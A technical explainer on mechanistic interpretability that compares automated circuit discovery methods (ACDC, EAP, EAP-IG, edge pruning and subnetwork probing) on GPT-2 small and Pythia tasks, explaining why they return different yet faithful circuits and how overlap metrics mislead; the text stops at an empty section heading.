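# Disagreement between automated circuit discovery methods on the same transformer task

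## Circuits, test tasks and measures of overlap

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. Much of the work on language models concerns circuits. Researchers represent the model as a computational graph, in which the nodes are the model's components and each edge carries one component's output to another's input. They then search for a small subgraph, the circuit, that accounts for the model's behaviour on one narrow task. Researchers found the first circuits by hand, which was slow, but several algorithms have since automated the search. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) removes edges one at a time and measures the effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variant with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimate each edge's effect from gradients, while edge pruning and subnetwork probing train a mask over the graph.

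Two of these algorithms, run on the same model and task, often return different sets of edges, and both sets can seem to work. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG on a copying task in Pythia, a family of open language models. The EAP and EAP-IG circuits overlapped with ACDC's by 0.28 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 means identical. However, in the models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's kept only 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79 to 99%.

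*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two very different circuits that both work in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. One has 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, with only 96 in common, and with either circuit alone the model chose the right answer on every test prompt. A single algorithm found both, with an added penalty for reusing edges, so the pair doesn't show how often ordinary runs of different methods differ this much. Papers also differ in what they count as an edge, how they remove one and what score they accept as "working", and how surprising these results are depends on those choices.

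### From transformer to graph

A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer in GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the whole arrangement in terms of a residual stream: a running vector at each position, to which every head and every MLP adds its output. At any depth the stream is the sum of the original token embedding and everything that earlier components have added:

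final stream = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

The output of a head in layer 2 therefore reaches a head in layer 9 directly, without passing through layers 3 to 8. This is why the graph has an edge from every node to every later node. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they have no edges to each other, but they do feed their layer's MLP.

GPT-2 small has 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLPs, an input and an output. Each head takes query and key inputs, which determine which earlier tokens it attends to, and a value input, which determines what it copies from them. The number of edges depends on whether these three inputs are counted separately. If they are, 31,320 edges run into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same total. If each head is treated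 as having a single input, the total drops to 11,611. Pythia-160m also has 12 layers of 12 heads, and Bayat Makou and colleagues count 11,467 edges in it, which is consistent with one input per head. Their total is 144 lower because Pythia runs each layer's MLP in parallel with its heads, so no edges run from heads to the MLP in their own layer. A circuit with "1% of edges" can therefore have 325 edges in one paper and 116 in another, even when the models have the same number of layers and heads.

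Researchers can also choose a finer graph, such as one that separates single neurons or single token positions, according to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced ACDC. Automated methods usually pool token positions, so an edge is in the circuit at every position or at none. Two circuits that use the same edge at different words of the sentence then look the same.

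### Indirect object identification and greater-than

Two tasks recur in comparisons of methods on GPT-2 small. One is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A clean input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. For the corrupted input, Hanna and colleagues (2024) change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

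The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. On the 1,000 sentences from Hanna and colleagues (2024), the mean was 3.80 on clean inputs and 0.03 on corrupted ones.

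The choice of corruption can change which edges look important. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names in the sentence with three unrelated ones. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so everything it computes before the first altered word is identical in the clean and corrupted runs. If only the second "John" changes, swapping an edge's signal at the earlier positions has no effect, and an edge that only picks up the name "Mary" where it first occurs can look unimportant. With three new names, the same edge can look important. Two methods run with different corruptions may therefore disagree for reasons that have little to do with either algorithm.

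Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, built the second task from sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 41 is valid. They left out years that GPT-2 reads as a single token, such as 1700, because they wanted answers to be tokenized as they are in ordinary text, where "17" is never followed by a separate "00". The corrupted input changes 1741 to 1701, so that endings from 02 to 41 also become valid.

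Here the metric is the probability difference, which runs from −1 to 1. For the start year 1741, it is the total probability on endings from 42 to 99 minus the total on endings from 00 to 41. Logits would be awkward because they are not normalised and cannot sensibly be summed over 58 right answers and 42 wrong ones. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 examples. Hanna and colleagues (2024) report 0.81 on clean inputs and −0.46 on corrupted ones. The corrupted score is negative because, after "1701", the model puts much of its probability on endings that would be wrong for 1741.

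### Ablation and faithfulness

To test a circuit, researchers run the model on clean inputs and ablate every edge outside the circuit, which means that they replace the value the edge carries. Resample ablation (some papers call it an interchange intervention, or simply patching) takes the replacement from a run on the corrupted input. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues (2024), a node receives the following sum over its incoming edges:

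Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ]

where i is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 otherwise, z is the sender's output in the current run and z′ is its output on the corrupted input. The current output z need not equal the sender's output in an ordinary clean run, since some of the sender's own inputs may carry corrupted values. With every edge in the circuit the formula gives back the clean run, and with none it gives the corrupted run.

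Mean ablation replaces a sender's output with its average over a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over their three-name sentences, separately for each sentence template, which preserved grammatical information but removed information about particular names. They also tried zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros, and found the results noisy. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a sender's average output as a constant offset. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling for similar reasons, since zeros and averages can put the model in states that no real input produces.

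However, a resampled edge still carries whatever the clean and corrupted sentences have in common, which is most of the sentence, so a circuit can rely on this shared information without including the edges that supply it. Chen and colleagues used zero ablation for their pair of circuits so that information could flow only through the selected edges. When they ran ACDC on IOI at one fixed threshold, the circuits averaged 353 edges under resample ablation and 2,195 under zero ablation.

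Faithfulness is the degree to which the model keeps its behaviour under this treatment. Hanna and colleagues (2024) put it on a common scale for all tasks:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the metric with only the circuit intact, b is the full model's metric on clean inputs and b′ is its metric on corrupted inputs. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. On their IOI data, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.23 scores (3.23 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or 0.85. A greater-than circuit gets the same score with a probability difference of 0.62. Low scores are harder to compare across tasks. A greater-than circuit with no preference between right and wrong years has a probability difference of 0 but still scores 0.46 / 1.27, or 0.36, while an IOI circuit with no preference between the names scores about 0. A circuit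 can also score above 1 if it leaves out components that push against the right answer.

Some papers define faithfulness differently. Wang and colleagues use the unnormalised gap between the model's logit difference and the circuit's. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the circuit's whole distribution over next tokens departs from the model's, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues report accuracy, which for IOI is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name. Accuracy is the most lenient of these measures. A circuit that put "Mary" ahead by a logit difference of 0.1 on every prompt would have 100% accuracy but, on the baselines above, a normalised faithfulness of about 0.02. The perfect accuracy of the 1,158- and 1,289-edge circuits therefore doesn't show how much of the model's logit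 difference either one preserves.

### Shared nodes and shared edges

The standard measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), or the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number found in either. Containment instead divides the shared edges by the number of edges in the smaller circuit. Both measures also work for nodes, but node and edge scores for the same two circuits can differ greatly.

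Node overlap is usually higher than edge overlap, because circuits that share an edge also share both of its nodes, but they can share nodes without sharing any edges. For example, if one circuit consists of the edges A→C and B→D, and another of A→D and B→C, their node IoU is 1 and their edge IoU is 0. Chance overlap is also higher for nodes, because a few hundred edges can touch a sizable share of the 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small. Two circuits that each touched 60 of those at random would share about 23, for a node IoU of 0.24, whereas two random sets of 400 edges would share about 5, for an edge IoU below 0.01.

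Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that circuits for different tasks overlapped more in their nodes than in their edges. Every pair of tasks had a node IoU of at least 0.25, while edge IoU was often between 0.05 and 0.15. Even for three variants of greater-than, where one would expect very similar circuits, node IoU was 0.6 or more and edge IoU was about 0.4.

Faithfulness tests can be loose in a similar way. Some keep all the outgoing edges of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit, so they test a larger subgraph than the one the algorithm selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with a test that kept only the selected edges.

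An IoU is informative only when compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, the sizes of the two IOI circuits, drawn from a graph of 32,500 edges would share on average 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500, or about 46 edges. Their union would have about 2,401 edges, giving an IoU of 1.9%. The real circuits shared 96 edges, an IoU of 4.1%, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to chance. That description is fair in that the circuits share few edges, but their IoU is also about twice the chance figure. Hanna and colleagues (2024) test overlaps against the hypergeometric distribution, the distribution of matches between two random draws from one pool. For these sizes its standard deviation is about 6.5 edges, so 96 is more than seven standard deviations above the expected number. Random sets are also a weak baseline, because a few edges, such as the one from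 the input to the first MLP, are so often necessary that almost any two working circuits will share them.

Chance overlap grows with circuit density. If two random circuits each contain a fraction p of all edges, their expected IoU is roughly p / (2 − p). Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC retained 30.9% of the edges in the smallest Pythia model and 2.8% in the largest they tested, so the IoU expected by chance is about 0.18 in the smallest model and 0.014 in the largest. The same raw IoU would therefore be much stronger evidence of agreement in the larger model.

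Circuit size also limits IoU, which cannot exceed the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's. If one method returns 400 edges and another returns 1,000 that include all 400, the IoU is 0.4, although containment is 1. In one run on greater-than, ACDC selected 68 edges, so its IoU with any 1,000-edge circuit could not exceed 0.07.

Containment has the opposite weakness, since the full model contains every circuit. A 400-edge circuit in GPT-2 small would have a containment of about 0.03 by chance against a random set of 1,000 edges, and about 0.31 against a random set of 10,000. Hanna and colleagues (2024) tried a closely related measure, the fraction of one circuit's edges that another recovers, and found that it exaggerated the similarity of some unrelated tasks, including pairs involving one unusually large circuit.

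Comparing circuits of equal size keeps size differences from lowering the IoU, but one of the circuits may then barely perform the task, as EAP-IG's circuits did in Pythia when matched to the size of ACDC's. Matching circuits on faithfulness avoids this but lets their sizes differ, so such a comparison needs to report containment and both edge counts alongside the IoU.

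## How the five methods choose edges

The five methods differ in how they decide which edges to discard. Each has a setting that controls how many edges it keeps, so it can return anything from a handful of edges to most of the graph.

### ACDC

ACDC starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. The version that Conmy and colleagues published runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted inputs and store every node's output.
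2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
3. At each node, go through the incoming edges one at a time. Replace what the edge carries with the stored corrupted value, leave all earlier removals in place, and run the model on the clean inputs.
4. If the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

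In symbols, ACDC removes edge e from the current subgraph H if

D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

where G is the full model and D is the KL divergence, averaged over prompts. The edges that remain at the end are the circuit.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal, but thousands of removals that each do slightly less damage than τ can add up to a large loss. Researchers therefore can't know the circuit's size or faithfulness until the run ends, and they usually try a range of thresholds. On IOI, Conmy and colleagues got a circuit with nine attention heads at τ = 0.0575. At τ = 0.00398, on a more finely divided graph, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges.

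Because ACDC works backwards, it can remove whole components. Once it has removed every edge that leaves a head, nothing the head receives can affect the output, so ACDC removes all the head's incoming edges too.

The order in which ACDC visits the edges into a node is configurable. By default, it goes from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, but Conmy and colleagues reversed the head order in one experiment because doing so gave better results. The order matters because ACDC tests each edge in a model already altered by earlier removals.

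Each test needs its own forward pass, which makes ACDC slow. The nine-head IOI run used 50 prompts and took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU, but some runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours.

### EAP

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these separate runs with an estimate. Removing the edge from node u to node v changes v's input by z′ᵤ − zᵤ, the difference between u's corrupted and clean outputs. The gradient of a loss L with respect to v's input gives the rate at which L responds to small changes there. Multiplying the two gives a first-order estimate of the effect of removing the edge:

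score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v), with the gradient taken on the clean input

The loss is usually the task metric with its sign flipped, so a positive score means that removing the edge should hurt performance.

EAP needs one forward pass on the corrupted input, one on the clean input, and one backward pass. All edges into v share the same gradient, and all edges out of u share the same activation difference, so these three passes produce every vector needed to score the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Each score is a dot product of two of these vectors. Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of each score, average over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, sort the edges and keep the top n.

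EAP's estimate of an edge's effect can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared each edge's EAP score with the measured effect of ablating that edge alone in a four-layer model that completes Python docstrings. The two were weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the slope of the fitted line suggested that EAP overstated effects about twofold.

The approximation fails badly where the gradient is zero. Suppose a node computes y = min(1, 2a), where a is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Removing the edge that carries a takes y from 1 to 0, so the edge is essential. But the function is flat at a = 1, because y stays at 1 until a falls below 0.5. The gradient there is 0, so the EAP score is also 0 and the essential edge ranks at the bottom. Something similar can happen in a transformer when a head already places nearly all of its attention on one token. Small changes to the head's query then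 have almost no effect, although a large change would redirect the attention.

EAP cannot use KL divergence as its loss. It takes gradients with nothing ablated, where the model's divergence from itself is zero. Since this is the minimum, every gradient is zero, and every edge would score zero. EAP therefore uses a task metric such as logit difference, while ACDC normally uses KL divergence. This difference alone could make the two methods choose different edges.

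### EAP-IG

Hanna and colleagues (2024) addressed the zero-gradient problem with integrated gradients, a technique that researchers had developed to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. EAP-IG mixes the corrupted and clean input embeddings in several proportions, runs the model on each mixture and averages the gradients:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/K) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v), with the gradient taken at x′ + (k/K)(x − x′)

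Here x and x′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, K is the number of steps, and k runs from 1 to K. When K = 1, the only point is the clean input, so the method reduces to EAP.

In the example above, with five steps, a takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradient of y is 2 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so its average is 0.8, close to the true effect of 1. Hanna and colleagues also used five steps, though integrated gradients normally need 20 to 300. On the three tasks where they varied the number of steps, circuits were about equally faithful with any number above two. The mixed inputs also make KL divergence usable, because the model's predictions on a mixture differ from its predictions on the clean input.

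To turn scores into a circuit, Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search instead of simply taking the n highest-scoring edges. The search starts with only the output node. At each step, it considers all edges that lead into a node already in the circuit and adds the one with the highest absolute score, along with its source node. After n steps, it repeatedly deletes any node that has no incoming or no outgoing edges, along with any edges still attached to it. Hanna and colleagues tried values of n from 30 to 1,000, and up to 2,000 where no smaller circuit was faithful.

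The evidence that EAP-IG is more accurate than EAP is mixed. Its scores correlated better with the measured single-edge effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task. However, its average error was not consistently lower, and its ranking of all edges was further from the measured ranking than EAP's was. It did better mainly among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most to a small circuit.

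The name EAP-IG also covers more than one algorithm. Some researchers interpolate internal activations instead of input embeddings, and the AutoCircuit software library's version of this produced less faithful circuits than Hanna and colleagues' version on every task but IOI. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging just two gradients, one from the clean input and one from the corrupted input, which did worse than EAP-IG on only one of six tasks. Two papers that report "EAP-IG circuits" may therefore have used different procedures.

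### Edge pruning

Both EAP and EAP-IG judge each edge by itself and assume that the effects of many removals simply add up. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead train the whole set of edges together. Every edge gets a mask value w between 0 and 1, and node v receives

Σᵤ [ w · zᵤ + (1 − w) · z′ᵤ ]

This is the sum used in the faithfulness test, except that an edge can be partly in the circuit. An edge with w = 0.7 carries 70% of the current signal and 30% of the corrupted one. Because the output changes smoothly with w, gradient descent can adjust the masks while the model's own weights stay fixed. The training loss is

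KL divergence + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

where s is the current sparsity, meaning the share of edges removed, and t is a target. The procedure also updates λ₁ and λ₂ during training, in the direction that raises the loss, so that the masks cannot settle far from the target. In GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 32 examples and raised t gradually over the first 2,500.

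Mask values between 0 and 1 don't define a circuit, so the method pushes them towards 0 or 1. It draws each value at random from a hard concrete distribution. To do this, it combines random noise with a trainable parameter, squeezes the result into the range 0 to 1, stretches that range to −0.1 to 1.1, and then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many values therefore land exactly on 0 or 1, and training adjusts the parameter to make one or the other more likely.

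Each node also has a mask, and an edge stays only if both its own mask and the mask of its source node are on. Bhaskar and colleagues added the node masks because high sparsity was hard to reach in training without them. Turning off a node's mask removes all of its outgoing edges at once, which probably favours circuits whose edges come from relatively few nodes.

After training, the procedure rounds every mask to 0 or 1. It uses the average mask value as the share to keep, then searches for the cutoff that gives that share. The cutoff is usually between 0.2 and 0.8. Because of this rounding, the final circuit can differ somewhat from the partly masked model that training optimised.

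Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of the methods on 200 IOI examples with one H100 GPU. EAP took 21 seconds, edge pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than 5 hours. With 400 examples, ACDC's time roughly doubled, but edge pruning took only 3 minutes longer because its number of training steps was fixed.

### Subnetwork probing

Subnetwork probing also uses masks, but on nodes. Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush introduced it in 2021 to find parts of a network from which a simple classifier, or probe, could read linguistic information. To compare it with ACDC, Conmy and colleagues dropped the probe, used KL divergence as the loss, and made each mask blend a node's clean and corrupted activations instead of scaling weights towards zero.

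In the adapted version, node u with mask wᵤ sends wᵤ · zᵤ + (1 − wᵤ) · z′ᵤ to every later node. Training minimises

KL divergence + λ × (penalty on the number of nodes kept)

and then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Conmy and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 250.

The result is a set of nodes, which has to be converted into a set of edges for comparison with an ACDC or EAP circuit. Conmy and colleagues count every edge between two unmasked nodes, which can add many edges that the model doesn't use for the task. Suppose A and B are heads in one layer, C and D are heads in a later layer, and the model relies only on the edges A→C and B→D. A node mask that correctly keeps only these four heads also includes A→D and B→C, so its IoU with the correct edge circuit is 0.5.

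When a node mask is converted to edges, the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes kept. If a mask keeps 22 nodes and no two are in the same layer position, every pair shares an edge, which gives 231 edges. An edge method could connect the same 22 nodes with 21 edges. When a subnetwork-probing circuit overlaps poorly with an ACDC circuit, some of the mismatch may therefore come from this conversion and not from disagreement about which components matter.

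### A toy model with two edges

All five methods can disagree even when there are only two edges to choose from. Let nodes a and b each have an edge to an output node that computes

y = min(1, a + b)

The values a, b and y are all 1 on the clean input and all 0 on the corrupted one. Either edge alone is enough to keep y at 1, as in an OR gate. The toy has no probability distribution over outputs, so the distance between a circuit's y and the full model's y stands in for KL divergence.

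EAP gives both edges a score of 0. On the clean input, a + b is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so the gradient is 0. Unlike the zero in the one-input example, this estimate is correct, because removing either edge alone leaves y unchanged. In a larger model, both edges would then rank below any edge with a small but non-zero effect.

EAP-IG gives both edges the same positive score. With five steps, a + b takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient of y is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so each edge scores 0.4. With many more steps, the score approaches 0.5. If the circuit can include two edges, EAP-IG keeps both. If it can include only one, the choice depends on the tie-breaking rule. EAP's score of 0 is a better estimate of the effect of removing one edge, but 0.4 is far more useful for finding a circuit. This may partly explain why Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG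 gave more faithful circuits without consistently estimating single-edge effects better.

ACDC keeps exactly one edge. If it visits a's edge first, it discards that edge because removing it leaves y at 1. Removing b's edge would then change y from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it for any threshold up to 1. If ACDC visits b's edge first, it keeps a's edge instead.

For the mask methods, the output is y = min(1, wₐ + w_b). Keeping both edges adds a penalty without improving the output, while keeping neither loses the output. If the penalty for one edge is smaller than the loss from getting y wrong, it is best to keep one edge, and either works equally well. Setting both masks to 0.5 would also give y = 1 with the same penalty, but masks are sampled randomly during training. If each edge is independently on half the time, both are off a quarter of the time and the average y is only 0.75. Training therefore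 favors keeping a single edge, and which one is random. Edge pruning reaches this result with masks on the edges, and subnetwork probing with masks on a and b.

Two runs can therefore return the circuits {a} and {b}, which are both perfectly faithful but have an IoU of 0 with each other. The runs may use different methods, or the same method with a different order or random seed. The circuit {a, b} is equally faithful and has an IoU of 0.5 with each of the others. It is the only one of the three that shows the model has a backup.

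Conmy and colleagues implemented this toy example as a one-layer transformer whose MLP acts as an OR gate on the outputs of two heads, and tested it with zero ablation. ACDC and subnetwork probing each found one of the two heads. Subnetwork probing also included several nodes that the gate doesn't need, some of which the researchers could not explain. An older method that ranks heads by gradient found neither head. Conmy and colleagues add that EAP is no better at finding OR gates.

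### Method and settings

The toy example applies every method to the same two edges and inputs, so any differences in the results come from the algorithms. Published circuits can rarely be compared this cleanly. The table below gives the usual form of each method.

| | ACDC | EAP | EAP-IG | Edge pruning | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses among | edges | edges | edges | edges | nodes |
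| Rest of the model while it judges an edge or node | earlier removals stay ablated | intact | intact, on mixed inputs | masked and trained at the same time | masked and trained at the same time |
| Usual loss | KL | task metric | task metric or KL | KL | KL |
| Size depends on | threshold τ | edge count n | edge count n | target sparsity t | penalty λ |
| Main cost | a forward pass per edge | two forward passes, one backward | about K times EAP | thousands of training steps | mask training |

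Each method is most clearly defined by the state of the rest of the model while it evaluates an edge or node. ACDC tests edges in a model from which it has already removed others, while EAP is fast because it doesn't recalculate every score after each removal. The choice between edges and nodes is nearly as basic, although subnetwork probing with masks on edges would be close to edge pruning. Most other differences are settings that researchers could standardize across methods.

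One choice is whether to split attention heads into query, key and value inputs. Conmy and colleagues left heads whole in their nine-head IOI run and split them in other runs. Split graphs can also differ slightly in their number of edges. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 and Hanna and colleagues count 32,491, a difference of 432, or exactly three per head. That would fit if Conmy and colleagues also count the links from each head's query, key and value inputs to its own output.

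Researchers also choose the loss, although EAP cannot use KL divergence. Runs of the same method can use different losses. The 68-edge greater-than circuit, for example, came from an ACDC run on probability difference. A task metric, unlike KL divergence, can reward a circuit for outperforming the full model. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference on IOI, some subgraphs scored above 15, against about 4 for the full model. Comparing ACDC on KL divergence with EAP on logit difference therefore cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the loss. Syed and colleagues partly avoided this problem by running ACDC on both losses when they compared it with EAP.

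Ranking edges by absolute score keeps those that hurt performance on the task as well as those that help, whereas ranking by signed score keeps only the helpful ones. GPT-2 small has heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name in IOI, and ranking by signed EAP scores leaves them out. ACDC's usual rule is also signed, since it drops any edge whose removal improves the circuit's score. ACDC didn't find these opposing heads at any threshold when its metric was logit difference, and it found them only at very low thresholds when the metric was KL divergence.

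Conmy and colleagues also tried having ACDC match the full model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but this was unstable. During one run of an early version of ACDC, the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, so whether ACDC kept an edge could depend on whether the subgraph was above or below the target when the edge was tested.

All five methods can in principle use resample, mean or zero ablation. ACDC found a larger circuit under zero ablation on both the IOI and docstring tasks. On the docstring task, the circuit had 177 edges under zero ablation, compared with 98 at the same threshold and metric.

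For EAP and EAP-IG, researchers must also choose how to turn scores into a circuit. A top-n list can include an edge into a node with no route to the output. The greedy search avoids this because it only adds edges that lead to the output, but it can still include nodes that receive nothing from the input. Under resample ablation, such a node produces exactly its corrupted output, so deleting its edges leaves faithfulness unchanged.

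There can be many of these dead edges. On a subject–verb agreement task, where GPT-2 has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's 1,000-edge circuit shrank to 807 edges after Hanna and colleagues deleted them. Its circuits of 100 and 200 edges disappeared. EAP had given a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, and without that edge many of the chosen heads received no clean signal. An IoU computed before the deletion counts edges that have no function. After the deletion, two circuits that both started with 1,000 edges may differ in size.

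Researchers also have to decide how to combine scores across token positions. EAP scores each edge at each token of the prompt, and researchers usually add these scores into one total. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that positive and negative scores then cancel. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of 0 and ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. Adding can also favour an edge with small effects at many positions over one with a large effect at a single position.

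Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small. They ranked all edges by EAP score twice, once adding scores across positions before taking absolute values and once taking absolute values first. The two lists of top 1% edges differed in 17.1% of their members, an IoU of about 0.71. Lists made with the same way of adding but from different samples of the data differed by only 3.9%, an IoU of about 0.92. Replacing the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any position changed 17.5% of the list. A difference of this size between two EAP circuits would not be evidence of a difference in algorithm, because the gradients and activations behind the scores are the same. Their solution is to treat the same connection at different positions as separate edges, which gave similar faithfulness on the greater-than task with far fewer edges.

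To compare only the algorithms, a researcher would have to use the same graph, prompts, corruption, ablation and treatment of positions for every method, choose a loss that every method can optimise, and delete dead edges from every circuit before comparing the circuits. If EAP is one of the methods, that loss has to be a task metric. Even then, the toy model could still yield either {a} or {b}, depending only on the order of ACDC's tests or the random draws in mask training.

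## Why several subgraphs can be equally faithful

Faithfulness shows that a subgraph is enough to reproduce a behaviour, not that other subgraphs would fail. In the two-edge toy model, {a} and {b} were both perfectly faithful but had no edge in common. The same can happen in a trained transformer wherever several components feed one receiver, and how many subgraphs are equally faithful depends on how the receiver combines its inputs.

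### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* sorts edges by how they combine at the receiving node. At an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all its inputs are intact. At an OR gate, any one input is enough. At an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share.

Circuit discovery usually works by noising, which means starting from a clean run and corrupting edges. Denoising is the reverse: it starts from a run on the corrupted input and restores clean values. For a gate with two inputs, changing one of them has these effects on the receiver:

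| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising: corrupt one input | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| Denoising: restore one input | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising therefore reveals every input to an AND or ADDER gate, but corrupting one input at a time doesn't reveal the inputs to an OR gate. Denoising reveals the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but misses those to AND gates. As in the toy model, ACDC and edge pruning find one input to an OR gate, EAP finds none, and EAP-IG can find both.

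Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness therefore contains all AND edges, all ADDER edges and any one edge from each OR gate. Ten separate OR gates with two inputs each would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such circuits, all equally small and equally faithful. Here, a circuit is complete if removing it makes the model do badly. The smallest complete circuit contains all OR edges, all ADDER edges and one edge from each AND gate, because losing one input is enough to disable an AND gate.

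To find the gates in GPT-2 small, they ran ACDC, EAP and edge pruning with both noising and denoising. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two edges into the same receiver on IOI, 30 times per receiver. Removing a second AND edge did little further damage, removing a single OR edge did little damage, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The labels are approximate. A noising run of ACDC keeps one input to each OR gate, and denoising finds that edge too, so the rule would mislabel it ADDER. The rule also works poorly if the two circuits differ in size, and it has no label for other relations such as XOR.

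Combining the two directions gave more complete circuits on IOI, greater-than and a pronoun agreement task at every size from 100 to 5,000 edges, with about the same faithfulness. The circuits also varied less between random seeds. At 1,000 edges on IOI, two circuits differed on average on about 22 fewer edges for ACDC, 90 fewer for edge pruning and 5 fewer for EAP. Two circuits of that size can differ on up to 2,000 edges, so these reductions are modest unless the circuits were already very similar. EAP varied least, but on this account that is partly because it consistently misses the OR gates.

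The OR gates that ACDC found on IOI almost always joined heads with the same function in Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. This suggests that the heads joined by an OR gate duplicate one step rather than solve the task in different ways.

Taken literally, the gate analysis also limits how different two minimal faithful circuits can be, because both must contain every AND and ADDER edge. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that ACDC recovers roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. With those proportions, even two circuits that shared no OR edges would have an IoU of at least 2/3, far above the 4.1% for the IOI pair in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.

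However, the proof covers gates whose receiver directly influences the output. In a deeper graph, an OR gate near the output might join two long branches. A circuit that drops one branch can also drop every AND and ADDER edge that serves only that branch, so a single OR gate could produce two circuits with almost nothing in common.

ADDER gates also allow different circuits to pass if the threshold is below the full model's score. Suppose ten edges each add 0.4 to a logit difference of 4, and the corrupted baseline is 0. A circuit needs nine of them to reach a normalised faithfulness of 0.85, and any two nine-edge circuits have an IoU of at least 0.8. If the criterion is perfect accuracy instead, one edge is enough, so ten single-edge circuits with no overlap would pass.

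### Backup heads and the hydra effect

In the toy OR gate, both inputs are active on a clean prompt. Wang and colleagues found a different kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small. The model has name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and backup name-mover heads. According to Chen, Jin and colleagues, the backups are largely inactive in a normal run but restore performance when researchers ablate the main heads. They also cite McGrath and colleagues, who in 2023 described a more general version called the hydra effect, in which another component compensates when researchers ablate an important head or layer.

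Backups of this kind are hard for gradient methods to find. If a head does almost nothing on either the clean or the corrupted input, the difference between its two outputs is close to zero. EAP and EAP-IG both multiply by that difference, so they give the head's outgoing edges a score near zero, however many gradient steps EAP-IG takes. ACDC could keep the backup if it removed the main head first. The resulting circuit would be faithful but rely on a component that the intact model barely uses.

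Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that backups cannot explain the low-overlap circuits in their study, because those circuits are already active during normal operation. A circuit's accuracy in isolation cannot establish this, because their test zero-ablates about 96% of the edges, and a disruption that large could itself activate a backup.

### Testing every subgraph

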